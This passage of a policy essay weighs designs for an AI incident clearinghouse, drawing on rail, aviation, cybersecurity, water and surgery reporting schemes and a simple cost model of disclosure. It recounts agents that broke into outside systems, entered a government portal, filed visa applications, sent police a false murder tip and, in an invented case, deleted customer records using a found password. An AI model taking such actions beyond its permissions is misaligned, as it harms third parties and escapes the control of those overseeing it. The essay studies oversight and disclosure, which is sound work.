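Then, in February 2023, a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, forcing people to leave their homes and putting the industry under intense public pressure. The following month, every Class I railway promised to join C3RS. CBS News reported that two and a half years later, none had fully joined. The companies wanted changes to the scheme, which they called slow, less effective than their own systems and too lenient towards repeat offenders. A union official who took part in the talks said that railway representatives called it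 a "get-out-of-jail-free" programme.

The FRA ended the talks on March 13, 2025. By then 30 smaller freight and passenger railways were taking part in the reporting scheme, according to BLET, a union that represents train drivers. BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started limited trials. BNSF's trial ended on September 30, 2025, after negotiations failed, while Norfolk Southern agreed to continue its trial until August 2026 (American Train Dispatchers Association, *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF, but continue at NS*, 2025). The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has since published an evaluation of one large railway's trial, but it examines how the railway ran the scheme, not whether accidents fell.

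Publicity was therefore enough to get a promise from the largest railways but not to make them keep it. The derailment had put them all in the news, but the dispute over the terms of membership got much less attention.

Participants can also withdraw when their reports are most needed. Amtrak belonged to C3RS, but its unions had temporarily left during a contract dispute and after Amtrak adopted a strict policy of punishing safety violations. On April 3, 2016, an Amtrak train travelling at 99 miles per hour near Chester, Pennsylvania, struck a backhoe on the track. Two workers died and 39 other people were injured. Investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions, many of which workers or managers could have reported beforehand. They believed a close-call programme could have prevented the accident, although nobody can know whether anyone would have reported the relevant conditions.

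### The threat-data exchange that shrank

The cybersecurity agency CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, an exchange set up under the 2015 law whose legal protections matter to Gold Eagle. A participant's computers send the exchange technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The exchange automatically passes these indicators to other participants. Companies can contribute without revealing their names to one another.

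The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found in *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2022) that membership grew at first, in 2019 and 2020. But most of the indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. A hospital given only an internet address cannot tell who is using it, what they are after, or whether blocking it would also cut off a legitimate service.

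The exchange then shrank. The inspector general's next report, *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), found that the number of indicators shared fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, to the lowest level since 2017. The number of participants fell by more than half. CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping organisations that supplied data, and a major contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns.

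The volume of sharing fell even though the protections of the 2015 law remained in force throughout those years, so legal protection was not enough to keep people sharing. The fall also shows how fragile an exchange becomes when a few contributors supply much of its data. It does not show that participants became less safe, because a million outdated addresses may be worth less than one good warning, and the inspector general did not measure how many attacks the exchange had prevented.

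### Investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works in public but cannot order changes. After an investigation, it publishes the probable cause and sends recommendations to regulators, companies, unions or anyone else who could prevent a repeat. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and says recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five.

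That is a high rate for advice, but it doesn't measure the NTSB's effect on safety. Some recipients would have made the change anyway after a fatal accident. The NTSB decides what to recommend and whether the response is acceptable, and it accepts alternatives to what it asked for. A small change to a manual also counts as much toward the rate as a new national safety system.

The NTSB's influence also depends on more than the facts it reports. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days to each recommendation the department receives from the NTSB, and to give reasons for any refusal. A regulator that refuses must do so on the record, and could face difficult questions if a similar accident happens later. The FAA and the FRA can turn the recommendations they receive into binding rules for a whole industry.

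The history of automatic braking on American railways shows that advice may not be enough when following it is expensive. After two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB began recommending technology that could stop a train when its crew made a mistake, and it repeated the advice for decades with limited success. In September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal and hit a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Congress required such systems on major lines the following month, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

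The NTSB's investigations gave Congress a well-developed case for the law, but most railways did not install the technology until they had to. The evidence across all the NTSB's recommendations suggests that its influence comes from a combination of publicity and regulators that can act on its advice. It is hard to say how much the NTSB would achieve if nobody who received its reports could give orders.

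### Breach notices and state attorneys general

Data breach laws come closer to separating the three explanations, because American states adopted different versions at different times. Every state now requires companies to tell customers when someone has stolen their personal data. Some also require companies to tell the state attorney general or another regulator, who can investigate and sue.

Early research treated data breach notification laws as one kind of policy. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that adopting one reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) examined differences between the laws, using identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, as its measure.

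Kesari used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without a particular rule. It combines states that have not adopted the rule into a weighted average whose complaints closely match those of an adopting state before the rule. If complaints in that state fall below the average afterward, the gap is the estimated effect. The estimate can mislead if the match is poor or if the state made another relevant change at the same time.

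Laws that only required companies to notify customers of a breach had small effects. The 10.1% fall in complaints that Wei and Heim cite came from requiring notice to a state regulator. Customers were already receiving notices, so their learning of a breach does not easily explain the larger effect. A company that must notify an attorney general has to worry about being asked how the thieves got in and whether it broke the law. This evidence suggests that notice works better when it also goes to a regulator who can follow up.

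It does not entirely rule out publicity, because some attorneys general post the notices online, where journalists and competitors can find them. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of identity theft, since many victims never complain and others do not know how the thief got their data.

Kesari also found that complaints rose by about 4% under laws that did not exempt breaches with a low risk of harm, and so required more notices. One possible reason is that people who receive many notices about low-risk breaches start to ignore them all, including the one that should have made them freeze their credit. If so, a body that passes on every report it receives could make its recipients less careful.

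### Violation reports in the post

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must send it directly to customers, while smaller ones can share it in other ways, such as printing it in a newspaper.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations at suppliers that had to mail reports with the change at those that did not. Mailing reports reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

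The suppliers learned nothing new from these reports, because the results came from their own tests. State regulators also had the results already, and could punish violations both before and after the change. Mailing the reports mainly changed how many customers knew the results, so publicity is the best explanation. Since most households cannot switch to another water company, suppliers may have feared angry phone calls, local newspapers and town meetings more than the loss of customers.

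The result is strong evidence that publicity can add to regulation, but much weaker evidence that it can replace it, because the suppliers still had to meet legal limits. Customers could understand the report largely because a regulator had already defined what counted as a violation.

The drop in violations might also overstate how much cleaner the water became. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found in *Sampling Out* that some Massachusetts suppliers avoided violating a rule on bacteria by taking extra samples. A large supplier broke the rule if more than 5% of its monthly samples contained a certain group of bacteria. With three bad samples out of 40, or 7.5%, it was in violation, but another 20 clean samples would lower the rate to exactly 5% and remove the violation without any change in the water.

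Nobody has shown that the mailed reports caused the improvement. The extra sampling does not explain all of it, but the suppliers tested their own water and could influence the number that customers saw.

### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. They adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were. Patients could use the results to choose a surgeon, and surgeons with poor results had a reason to improve.

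*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, early in the programme. But a surgeon can also reduce a death rate by avoiding the patients most likely to die. Suppose 80 of a surgeon's 100 patients each have a 1% chance of dying and the other 20 each have a 10% chance. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon replaces ten of the high-risk patients with low-risk ones, the expected rate falls to 1.9% with no improvement in surgery.

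Risk adjustment is supposed to remove this reward, but it can only account for what is in the records. A surgeon who can see that a patient is frailer than the records show still has a reason to refuse to operate.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the problem by studying all older patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, as well as patients who had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in the heart attack group. If report cards improved care, that group as a whole should have done better in New York and Pennsylvania than in states without report cards.

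The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals. But surgeons shifted operations towards healthier patients, and overall the programme led to higher spending and worse health, especially for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards did more harm than good. The study covers only older patients in the government's Medicare insurance scheme and the first years of publication, and surgeons and patients may have adapted later.

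Publicity best explains what changed. Surgeons had always known that sicker patients were more likely to die, and publication gave them a new reason to avoid those patients. The water suppliers could not choose which customers to serve, which may be one reason the mailed reports did less harm.

A confidential programme for the same operation seemed to do better. In the 1990s all the heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared their results, visited one another's hospitals and trained in ways to improve. *A Regional Intervention to Improve the Hospital Mortality Associated With Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (O'Connor and colleagues, 1996) reported 24% fewer deaths than expected afterwards. With no public ranking, the surgeons had little to gain by refusing sick patients, so learning alone appears to have reduced deaths.

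However, *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali et al., 1997) found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by a similar amount in Massachusetts, which had neither public report cards nor a shared programme of this kind. The paper questioned how much credit either approach deserved. Surgery was improving across the region, so the falls of 41% in New York and 24% in northern New England probably include improvements that would have happened anyway.

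## Will developers report to a body that cannot punish them?

Developers reported several AI incidents in 2026 without any clear legal duty to, though usually weeks or months later. In most of the best-known cases, the affected organisation seems to have noticed nothing until the developer contacted it, so the developer could probably have kept quiet without being caught. An expert quoted by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

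### Four incidents and their dates

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Affected organisation learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Before OpenAI did | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | E-mail sent September 10 | By September 24, by the prime minister |
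| Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications | May and August (disputed) | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| Anthropic model sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, except the date of the company's own disclosure, July 21, which comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Sources disagree about the dates of the visa applications. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts one in May and 19 in August. But according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official dated the 19 to August 2025. If that is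 right, most of the applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

All the developers' notices appear to have been voluntary. The Hugging Face break-in fell below California's reporting threshold, and Australia is only now considering compulsory notification. Anthropic notified the State Department and the Philadelphia police before October 9, when the White House task force declared that notification was "not optional".

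Most of the delay came before the developers knew what had happened. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare incident within 55 days, and the company took another 29 days to e-mail Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the whole delay "unacceptable".

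Both companies spent at least part of the remaining time investigating. OpenAI said it had wanted to give Australian agencies a detailed account once it finished, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Anthropic contacted the police after a technical review, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

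The recipient can also be slow to act on a prompt report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to trace how OpenAI's e-mailed report was handled. Services Australia first saw the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived in a public inbox. Staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on the fifth day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on the ninth.

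A body with no power over developers could help with this. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of everything from pollution to railway accidents and passes each to the right agency. With a similar contact point for AI, OpenAI would not have had to guess which inbox to use.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Liability is the most obvious reason not to report. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that reporting to a federal database could lead to litigation. After the Medicare case, the Australian government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. In Pennsylvania it is a crime to knowingly give police a false report, but the law specifies "a person", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident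 involving fake homicide tip to police* points out. A company's lawyers might not want to test in court how that law applies to a model's developer.

Publicity about an incident can also harm a company more than the incident itself. Anthropic said the incidents in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", yet the report led to international headlines and a public demand from the White House. A company that kept similar incidents private would have faced neither.

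Developers also worry that a useful report may show rivals how they train and test their models. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share such details, and that competition may discourage voluntary reporting more in AI than in aviation.

Withholding information can also have good security reasons. Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed, at their request, to protect their systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. But security reasons can also help an agency avoid embarrassment. In the Medicare case, a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to comment publicly without mutual agreement. The agency had an unrepaired website to protect, but it was also facing an embarrassing story. A government clearinghouse would be in the same position whenever a reported incident involved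 the government's own systems.

A developer may also be unsure what it should report. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI complained in September that the industry had no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company described its own earlier disclosures as "ad hoc".

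OpenAI responded with a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable.

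OpenAI told reporters that the break-in at Hugging Face would have been one of these complex cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The six reports OpenAI published with the policy did not include the Medicare incident, although OpenAI's staff had recorded it a month earlier. Tom's Hardware suggests that OpenAI was handling it as a complex case. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible" when an incident affects a third party, but outsiders most need a firm deadline in those cases.

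Unclear rules also help companies that have already decided not to report. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited vague rules requiring them to hand over documents about safety defects. The carmakers denied that defects existed and gave regulators confusing answers, and one later recalled cars for a problem it had denied. Some state data-breach laws had a more specific loophole that exempted stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used it even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

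### Reasons to report anyway

The 2026 cases are good evidence that developers learn from one another's reports. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth, from January 2026, that the first search had missed.

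Anthropic found that all four had happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and that a set-up mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Any other company that used this partner would have wanted to know at once. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews, and says it discloses failures partly to prompt other developers to check. However, OpenAI's disclosure was public, so Anthropic did not need to report anything to benefit from it.

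Reporting may also help a company's reputation. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, argued that taking part would reduce a company's legal risk, because the company could show a court that it had learned from reported incidents and made improvements. But if a company did not act on what it learned, the same records could be evidence that it knew about a danger and ignored it.

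A company might also report because it expects someone else to reveal the incident. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. But *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. Services Australia also learned about its breach from OpenAI. These few cases suggest that developers should not count on victims to notice, but they cannot show how often incidents are detected, because incidents that nobody noticed or reported are missing from the record.

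### A worked example

Suppose a developer has had an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it would cost the company 10, in whatever unit it uses to add up legal fees, staff time and bad publicity. In return it would get access to other companies' reports, worth 3, if the clearinghouse shares them only with contributors. If the developer conceals the incident, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out and that it will pay a penalty of 20, so concealment has an expected cost of 4. It reports if:

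value of access + (chance of detection × penalty) > cost of reporting

The left side is 3 + 4 = 7, which is less than 10, so the developer does not report. If a promise of confidentiality halved the cost of reporting to 5, the developer would report. At the original cost of 10, it would also report if the chance of detection rose to 40%, because the left side would then be 3 + 8 = 11.

Opening the reports to everyone removes the 3, because a company that stays silent can read them too. The table compares the gain from reporting with its cost:

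| Conditions | Reports open to contributors only | Reports open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 7 against 10: silent | 4 against 10: silent |
| Confidentiality halves the cost | 7 against 5: reports | 4 against 5: silent |
| Detection rises to 40% | 11 against 10: reports | 8 against 10: silent |
| Both changes | 11 against 5: reports | 8 against 5: reports |

Once access is open, neither change is enough on its own. Each developer would like the others to report while it avoids the burden of reporting, and if they all reason this way, no one reports. Letting only contributors read the reports solves part of this problem, but it shuts out organisations, such as Services Australia, that have nothing to report and could still be harmed.

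On these numbers, a clearinghouse that cannot punish developers will get reports only if someone else can penalise concealment. The penalty of 20 could come from a court, a regulator acting under another law, or customers who leave. Without any such penalty, a developer that reported would gain access worth 3 but lose 5, even with confidentiality, so it would stay silent.

The example leaves out reasons for reporting that don't fit into a cost calculation. Anthropic reported a tip that a spam filter had caught and no detective had read, even though the chance of exposure was presumably small. Managers may think reporting is right, or want to influence future rules by showing how it should be done. But a clearinghouse also needs reports from companies that decide by calculating the costs.

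### Safe harbours and the objection from negligence

A safe harbour makes reporting less risky for a company by limiting how the report can be used against it. Wei and Heim find broad agreement among safety researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it harmed no one. Pilots have sent NASA millions of reports under a similar promise.

The evidence that companies will report is weaker. Most American railways stayed out of a scheme with similar protections, and businesses cut back on sharing threat data while a federal law still shielded them. A regulator can promise not to take away a pilot's licence, which is the pilot's main fear, but developers also fear bad publicity and lost customers, which no safe harbour can prevent. A federal promise would not bind an Australian court, and it would protect a developer in American state courts only if Congress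 wrote that protection into the law.

Critics could fairly object that immunity protects negligent companies. Suppose the company's engineers had twice warned managers that the coding agent could read stored passwords before it used a stray one, in the invented case, to delete 2,000 customer records. If filing a report cancelled the company's liability, the customers would bear the loss, and the managers would have less reason to act on later warnings.

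A narrower promise would protect the report but not the conduct it describes. The customers could still sue, using the database's logs and the engineers' warnings, but could not use the report as evidence against the company. The promise could also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, as aviation's does. These limits answer much of the objection, although some customers might never learn enough to bring a case. They also give the developer less reason to report. If the narrower promise cut the cost in the worked example only from 10 to 8, the developer would still not report.

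Another way to meet the objection would be to protect only developers that fix the problem. An official would then have to decide whether the repair was good enough, and making protection depend on that decision would put pressure on developers' safety practices. A safe harbour that depends only on a prompt and truthful report avoids this pressure, but it sometimes protects a company that has repaired nothing.

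### Confidentiality and competition law

Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons individuals do not report, according to the research Wei and Heim reviewed. The fear persists even in anonymous systems, and it can discourage staff from reporting internally if they know that a named report must later go to the government. But if a report is completely anonymous, investigators cannot contact the reporter for more details.

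Early signs suggest that anonymity alone may bring in few reports from companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's own reports on its models, but only two that companies had shared anonymously. The exercise was small, and METR did not set out to test whether anonymity encourages reporting.

A clearinghouse also cannot promise that others will keep an incident confidential. The Philadelphia police published their own statement on the day Anthropic released its report. In the worked example, confidentiality halves the cost of reporting, but it might reduce that cost much less for a developer that also had to notify an angry city government.

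Competition law could discourage developers from sharing reports directly with one another. Rivals that meet to discuss incidents might also discuss release dates or agree to hold back a product, which could look like a cartel. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 cybersecurity law then added an exemption for such sharing. Neither clearly covers reports of AI misbehaviour, so formal clearance would remove one reason not to share them.

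Antitrust protection would probably not produce many more reports by itself. OpenAI blamed its delay over Medicare on unfinished investigations, not competition law. A government clearinghouse also reduces the antitrust risk, because each developer can report to it separately and receive only the technical lesson, without talking to its rivals.

### Whistleblowers and victims

Employees and victims can make concealment riskier without any change in the clearinghouse's powers. Suppose five employees know about the incident in the worked example, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it to the authorities. The chance that someone reveals it rises from 20% to:

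1 − 0.80 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.38

The expected penalty is then 7.6. Adding 3 for contributor-only access brings the total to 10.6, just enough to make the developer report. Real employees influence one another, so their chances of speaking up are not independent, but a few employees who each have a small chance of speaking up can still change a company's decision.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team who sees a log of an incident may have less protection. OpenAI's policy lets any employee flag a case, but the company still decides what to publish. Nobody has shown how much either arrangement increases reporting, partly because both are new.

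A tip worries a developer only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If the clearinghouse forwarded tips to an attorney general, developers would have less reason to trust it with candid reports. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers who want both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each. Whistleblowers could go to an enforcement agency, while engineers and companies used the clearinghouse. An employee who only wanted others to learn from a mistake could also use the clearinghouse.

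Victims usually have less to lose by reporting, but they rarely report to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a public authority. A person harmed by an AI product would probably complain to the company whose app they were using, which may have bought the model from another company. Wei and Heim therefore recommend that both companies have channels for user complaints. The clearinghouse would still need a way to get those complaints, because a company that wants to conceal an incident can also conceal the complaint about it.

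Reports from the public can improve safety, according to research Wei and Heim cite, especially when a regulator can use them to enforce the rules. But victims see only part of an incident. A customer may know that records have vanished but not that the agent found a password in an old file. Such reports are more useful for identifying which developer a clearinghouse should ask than for explaining what went wrong.

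### Is a duty to report a form of directing?

If voluntary reporting brings in too few reports, a legislature can make it compulsory and still let a body without enforcement powers collect them. Legal requirements do produce reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which had to report, submitted 90% of the reports in the main American database of problems with drugs and medical devices.

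A duty to report what a company already knows is a command, but it does not direct the company's safety practices, even if a prosecutor can fine the company for not reporting. A developer can report that its agent deleted 2,000 records without changing the agent, and can argue publicly that no change is needed.

There is a good argument that a duty to report can still lead to officials directing developers. A report takes engineers' time and starts a conversation that the developer did not choose. If officials usually respond by demanding repairs, as the White House task force did after the visa disclosure, developers will come to see the report as the first stage of an order. The demand directs them, but the duty to report made it possible. To avoid this, a legislature would have to limit what officials may do with a report, as well as leave safety practice out of the reporting law.

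Such a narrow duty would have shortened only part of the delay in the 2026 incidents. If a law had required both companies to tell the affected organisation within three days of discovering an incident, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI about 26 days earlier, and the Philadelphia police from Anthropic about six days earlier. The law would not have changed the 55 and 72 days that passed before the companies noticed the incidents.

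To shorten the time developers take to discover incidents, a law would have to make them look for incidents, for instance by searching their test logs every week. The law would then be directing part of their safety work, and that part can be large. In one search, Anthropic used Claude to read 9.2 million transcripts that an automated filter had flagged.

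## Which designs direct developers least, and what do they give up?

An industry-run information exchange directs developers least, because no officials take part, and a hub inside a regulator directs them most. A voluntary public hub with no other powers falls in between, as does a public body that receives compulsory reports but may not use them for enforcement. Officials with less power depend more on companies to report honestly and act on warnings, and some companies will do neither.

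### One incident, four designs

The invented coding agent found a stray password and deleted 2,000 customer records. Suppose that on a Monday its developer traces the behaviour to training exercises, bought from an outside supplier, that rewarded agents for getting past login screens with any password they could find. Three rivals probably bought the same exercises, and thousands of businesses use their agents every day, so another deletion could happen within days.

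The table follows this incident through each design. The times are rough, but they borrow deadlines from existing laws and proposals where possible.

| Design | Who learns what, and when | Who can make anyone act |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary public hub | Hub staff learn the cause if and when the developer reports it; other contributors may hear before the public does | Nobody |
| Compulsory reports that officials may not use for enforcement | Staff learn the basic facts within one to three days; rivals and businesses could get a warning within the week | Nobody at the body itself; a regulator could act on evidence from elsewhere |
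| Hub inside a regulator | Officials learn the basic facts within a day or so and can demand the logs; rivals hear when officials contact them | The regulator, in one version with a court's approval |
| Industry exchange | Engineers at member companies could learn the full technical cause the same day; everyone else may learn nothing | Nobody |

### A voluntary hub

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a voluntary national hub that NIST would probably run, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. Its forms would accept a lot of detail but require very little. Only developers that let the hub share a redacted report with other contributors could get early or fuller access to those contributors' reports.

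If the developer reported the password incident on Wednesday, contributing rivals could know about the training exercises by Friday. The developer could also wait, as many companies do. The company Manifold Security collected 59 public incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* A company might tell a confidential hub sooner than it told the public, but the count leaves out incidents that companies never disclosed.

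Croxton and colleagues hope reports will let agencies recognise patterns early and respond with "standards, guidance, notifications, or rulemaking". Hub staff could share reports with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution against companies that volunteered them. The memo also lists favour with enforcement agencies as a reason to report. A developer's lawyers would want to know whether that favour depended only on reporting or also on making particular repairs.

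### Compulsory reports with limits on their use

The nearest models for the second design come from outside AI. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, writes that airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. The Board can only recommend changes, but its investigators can read flight logs and maintenance records and interview staff. After the crash of Colgan flight 3407, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the Board, raised the minimum experience for airline co-pilots to 1,500 flying hours.

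An even closer example is a 2022 cybersecurity law that, Dixon and Frase note, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The law also generally stops regulators from using a report filed only with CISA to take action against the company that filed it.

If the same deadline applied to AI, the body would have a report on the deleted records by Thursday. Its staff could contact the three rivals that day. They could also warn businesses that use coding agents, which may matter more, because a business needs only an afternoon to change its stored passwords and restrict what its agent can open, and doesn't have to wait for a developer to retrain a model.

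Suppose one rival replies that it will look into the matter next month. A narrow limit on the use of reports would protect only the developer that filed one, so staff could tell a regulator that the rival had ignored an urgent warning. Other developers would then treat the next warning almost as an order. A broad limit would prevent this, but staff could then only warn the rival's customers again.

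Dixon and Frase's hybrid could take this form, depending on who receives the reports. The recipient could be an independent government agency, professional association or oversight body. The hybrid combines mandatory reports of serious incidents, voluntary reports of other incidents, and reports from the public. If the developer stayed silent, the company that lost its records could report the deletion through the public channel. Dixon and Frase expect information to show where AI causes harm and give policymakers a sounder basis for regulation, so they too see it as a foundation for rules rather than a substitute.

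### A hub inside a regulator

Ortega proposes much stronger powers, but only for threats to national security. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no such threat. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, obtain logs and access to the model, and require all relevant developers to change their safety measures.

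In Ortega's own example, the agency's urgent steps are warnings, which a body without powers could also send, and its orders come weeks later. An attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer calls the agency six hours after finding out. The agency warns the grid company and passes the attacker's details to the police. It does not turn to the cause until 20 days after the report, and it then orders developers to test their models for the weakness that the attacker exploited.

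The password incident would count under this regime only if it contradicted a claim the developer had made, such as that the agent stays within its permissions. Developers would therefore have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega admits this and suggests that the government review each case before release. The proposal also covers only models already publicly released, so it would have missed the visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in, both of which began in companies' own tests.

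*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further. Its proposal would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would have to meet binding federal safety standards and report safety incidents promptly. Government examiners would test their models and inspect their practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, and an incident report could lead to a special examination.

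In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to a model's development or use, or order specific repairs. Either order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Deleted customer records might not count as severe harm, so officials might have to use an examination or a warning instead.

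ARI expects little from information alone. In its view, there are no standards if companies may define safety for themselves, and reports are useful mainly for keeping standards current and showing examiners where to look. The blueprint promises that no developer will be penalized "for a truthful disclosure alone" in regular filings on how far AI has automated its research, but it makes no equally clear promise about incident reports.

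This design openly directs developers, but it has an advantage over informal pressure. A company could read the standards in advance and challenge an emergency order in court, whereas it would struggle to appeal a phone call from the White House. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier model releases, using criteria it has not specified. If that is right, the realistic alternative to formal powers may be informal pressure rather than no pressure. David Robusto co-wrote the 2024 memo on the voluntary hub and contributed to the 2026 blueprint for binding standards, so the two designs do not come from rival camps.

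### An exchange run by industry

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's May 2026 issue brief, six firms have tried it out: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

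The password incident would probably qualify as a flaw, one of the three kinds of information that members share. An engineer could name the supplier and describe the exercises in full, and an engineer at a rival firm could search that firm's training data the same evening. No public body is likely to match that speed or detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the Forum working this way before the agreement, when it alerted researchers at other member firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

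But if one of the three rivals is not a member, it is not told. The businesses that use the agents are not told either, unless a member chooses to warn its customers, and warning customers is not on the published list of permitted uses. The Forum also wants to keep such sharing separate from legal duties to report. This helps members be candid, but it means that six competitors could know about a danger while the government did not.

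This design can influence developers only through the information they share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, says members have exchanged better safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped their efforts to improve their models. It gives no figures and no example that an outsider could check. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and to explore channels to governments. This would widen its reach but might make members more guarded about what they share.

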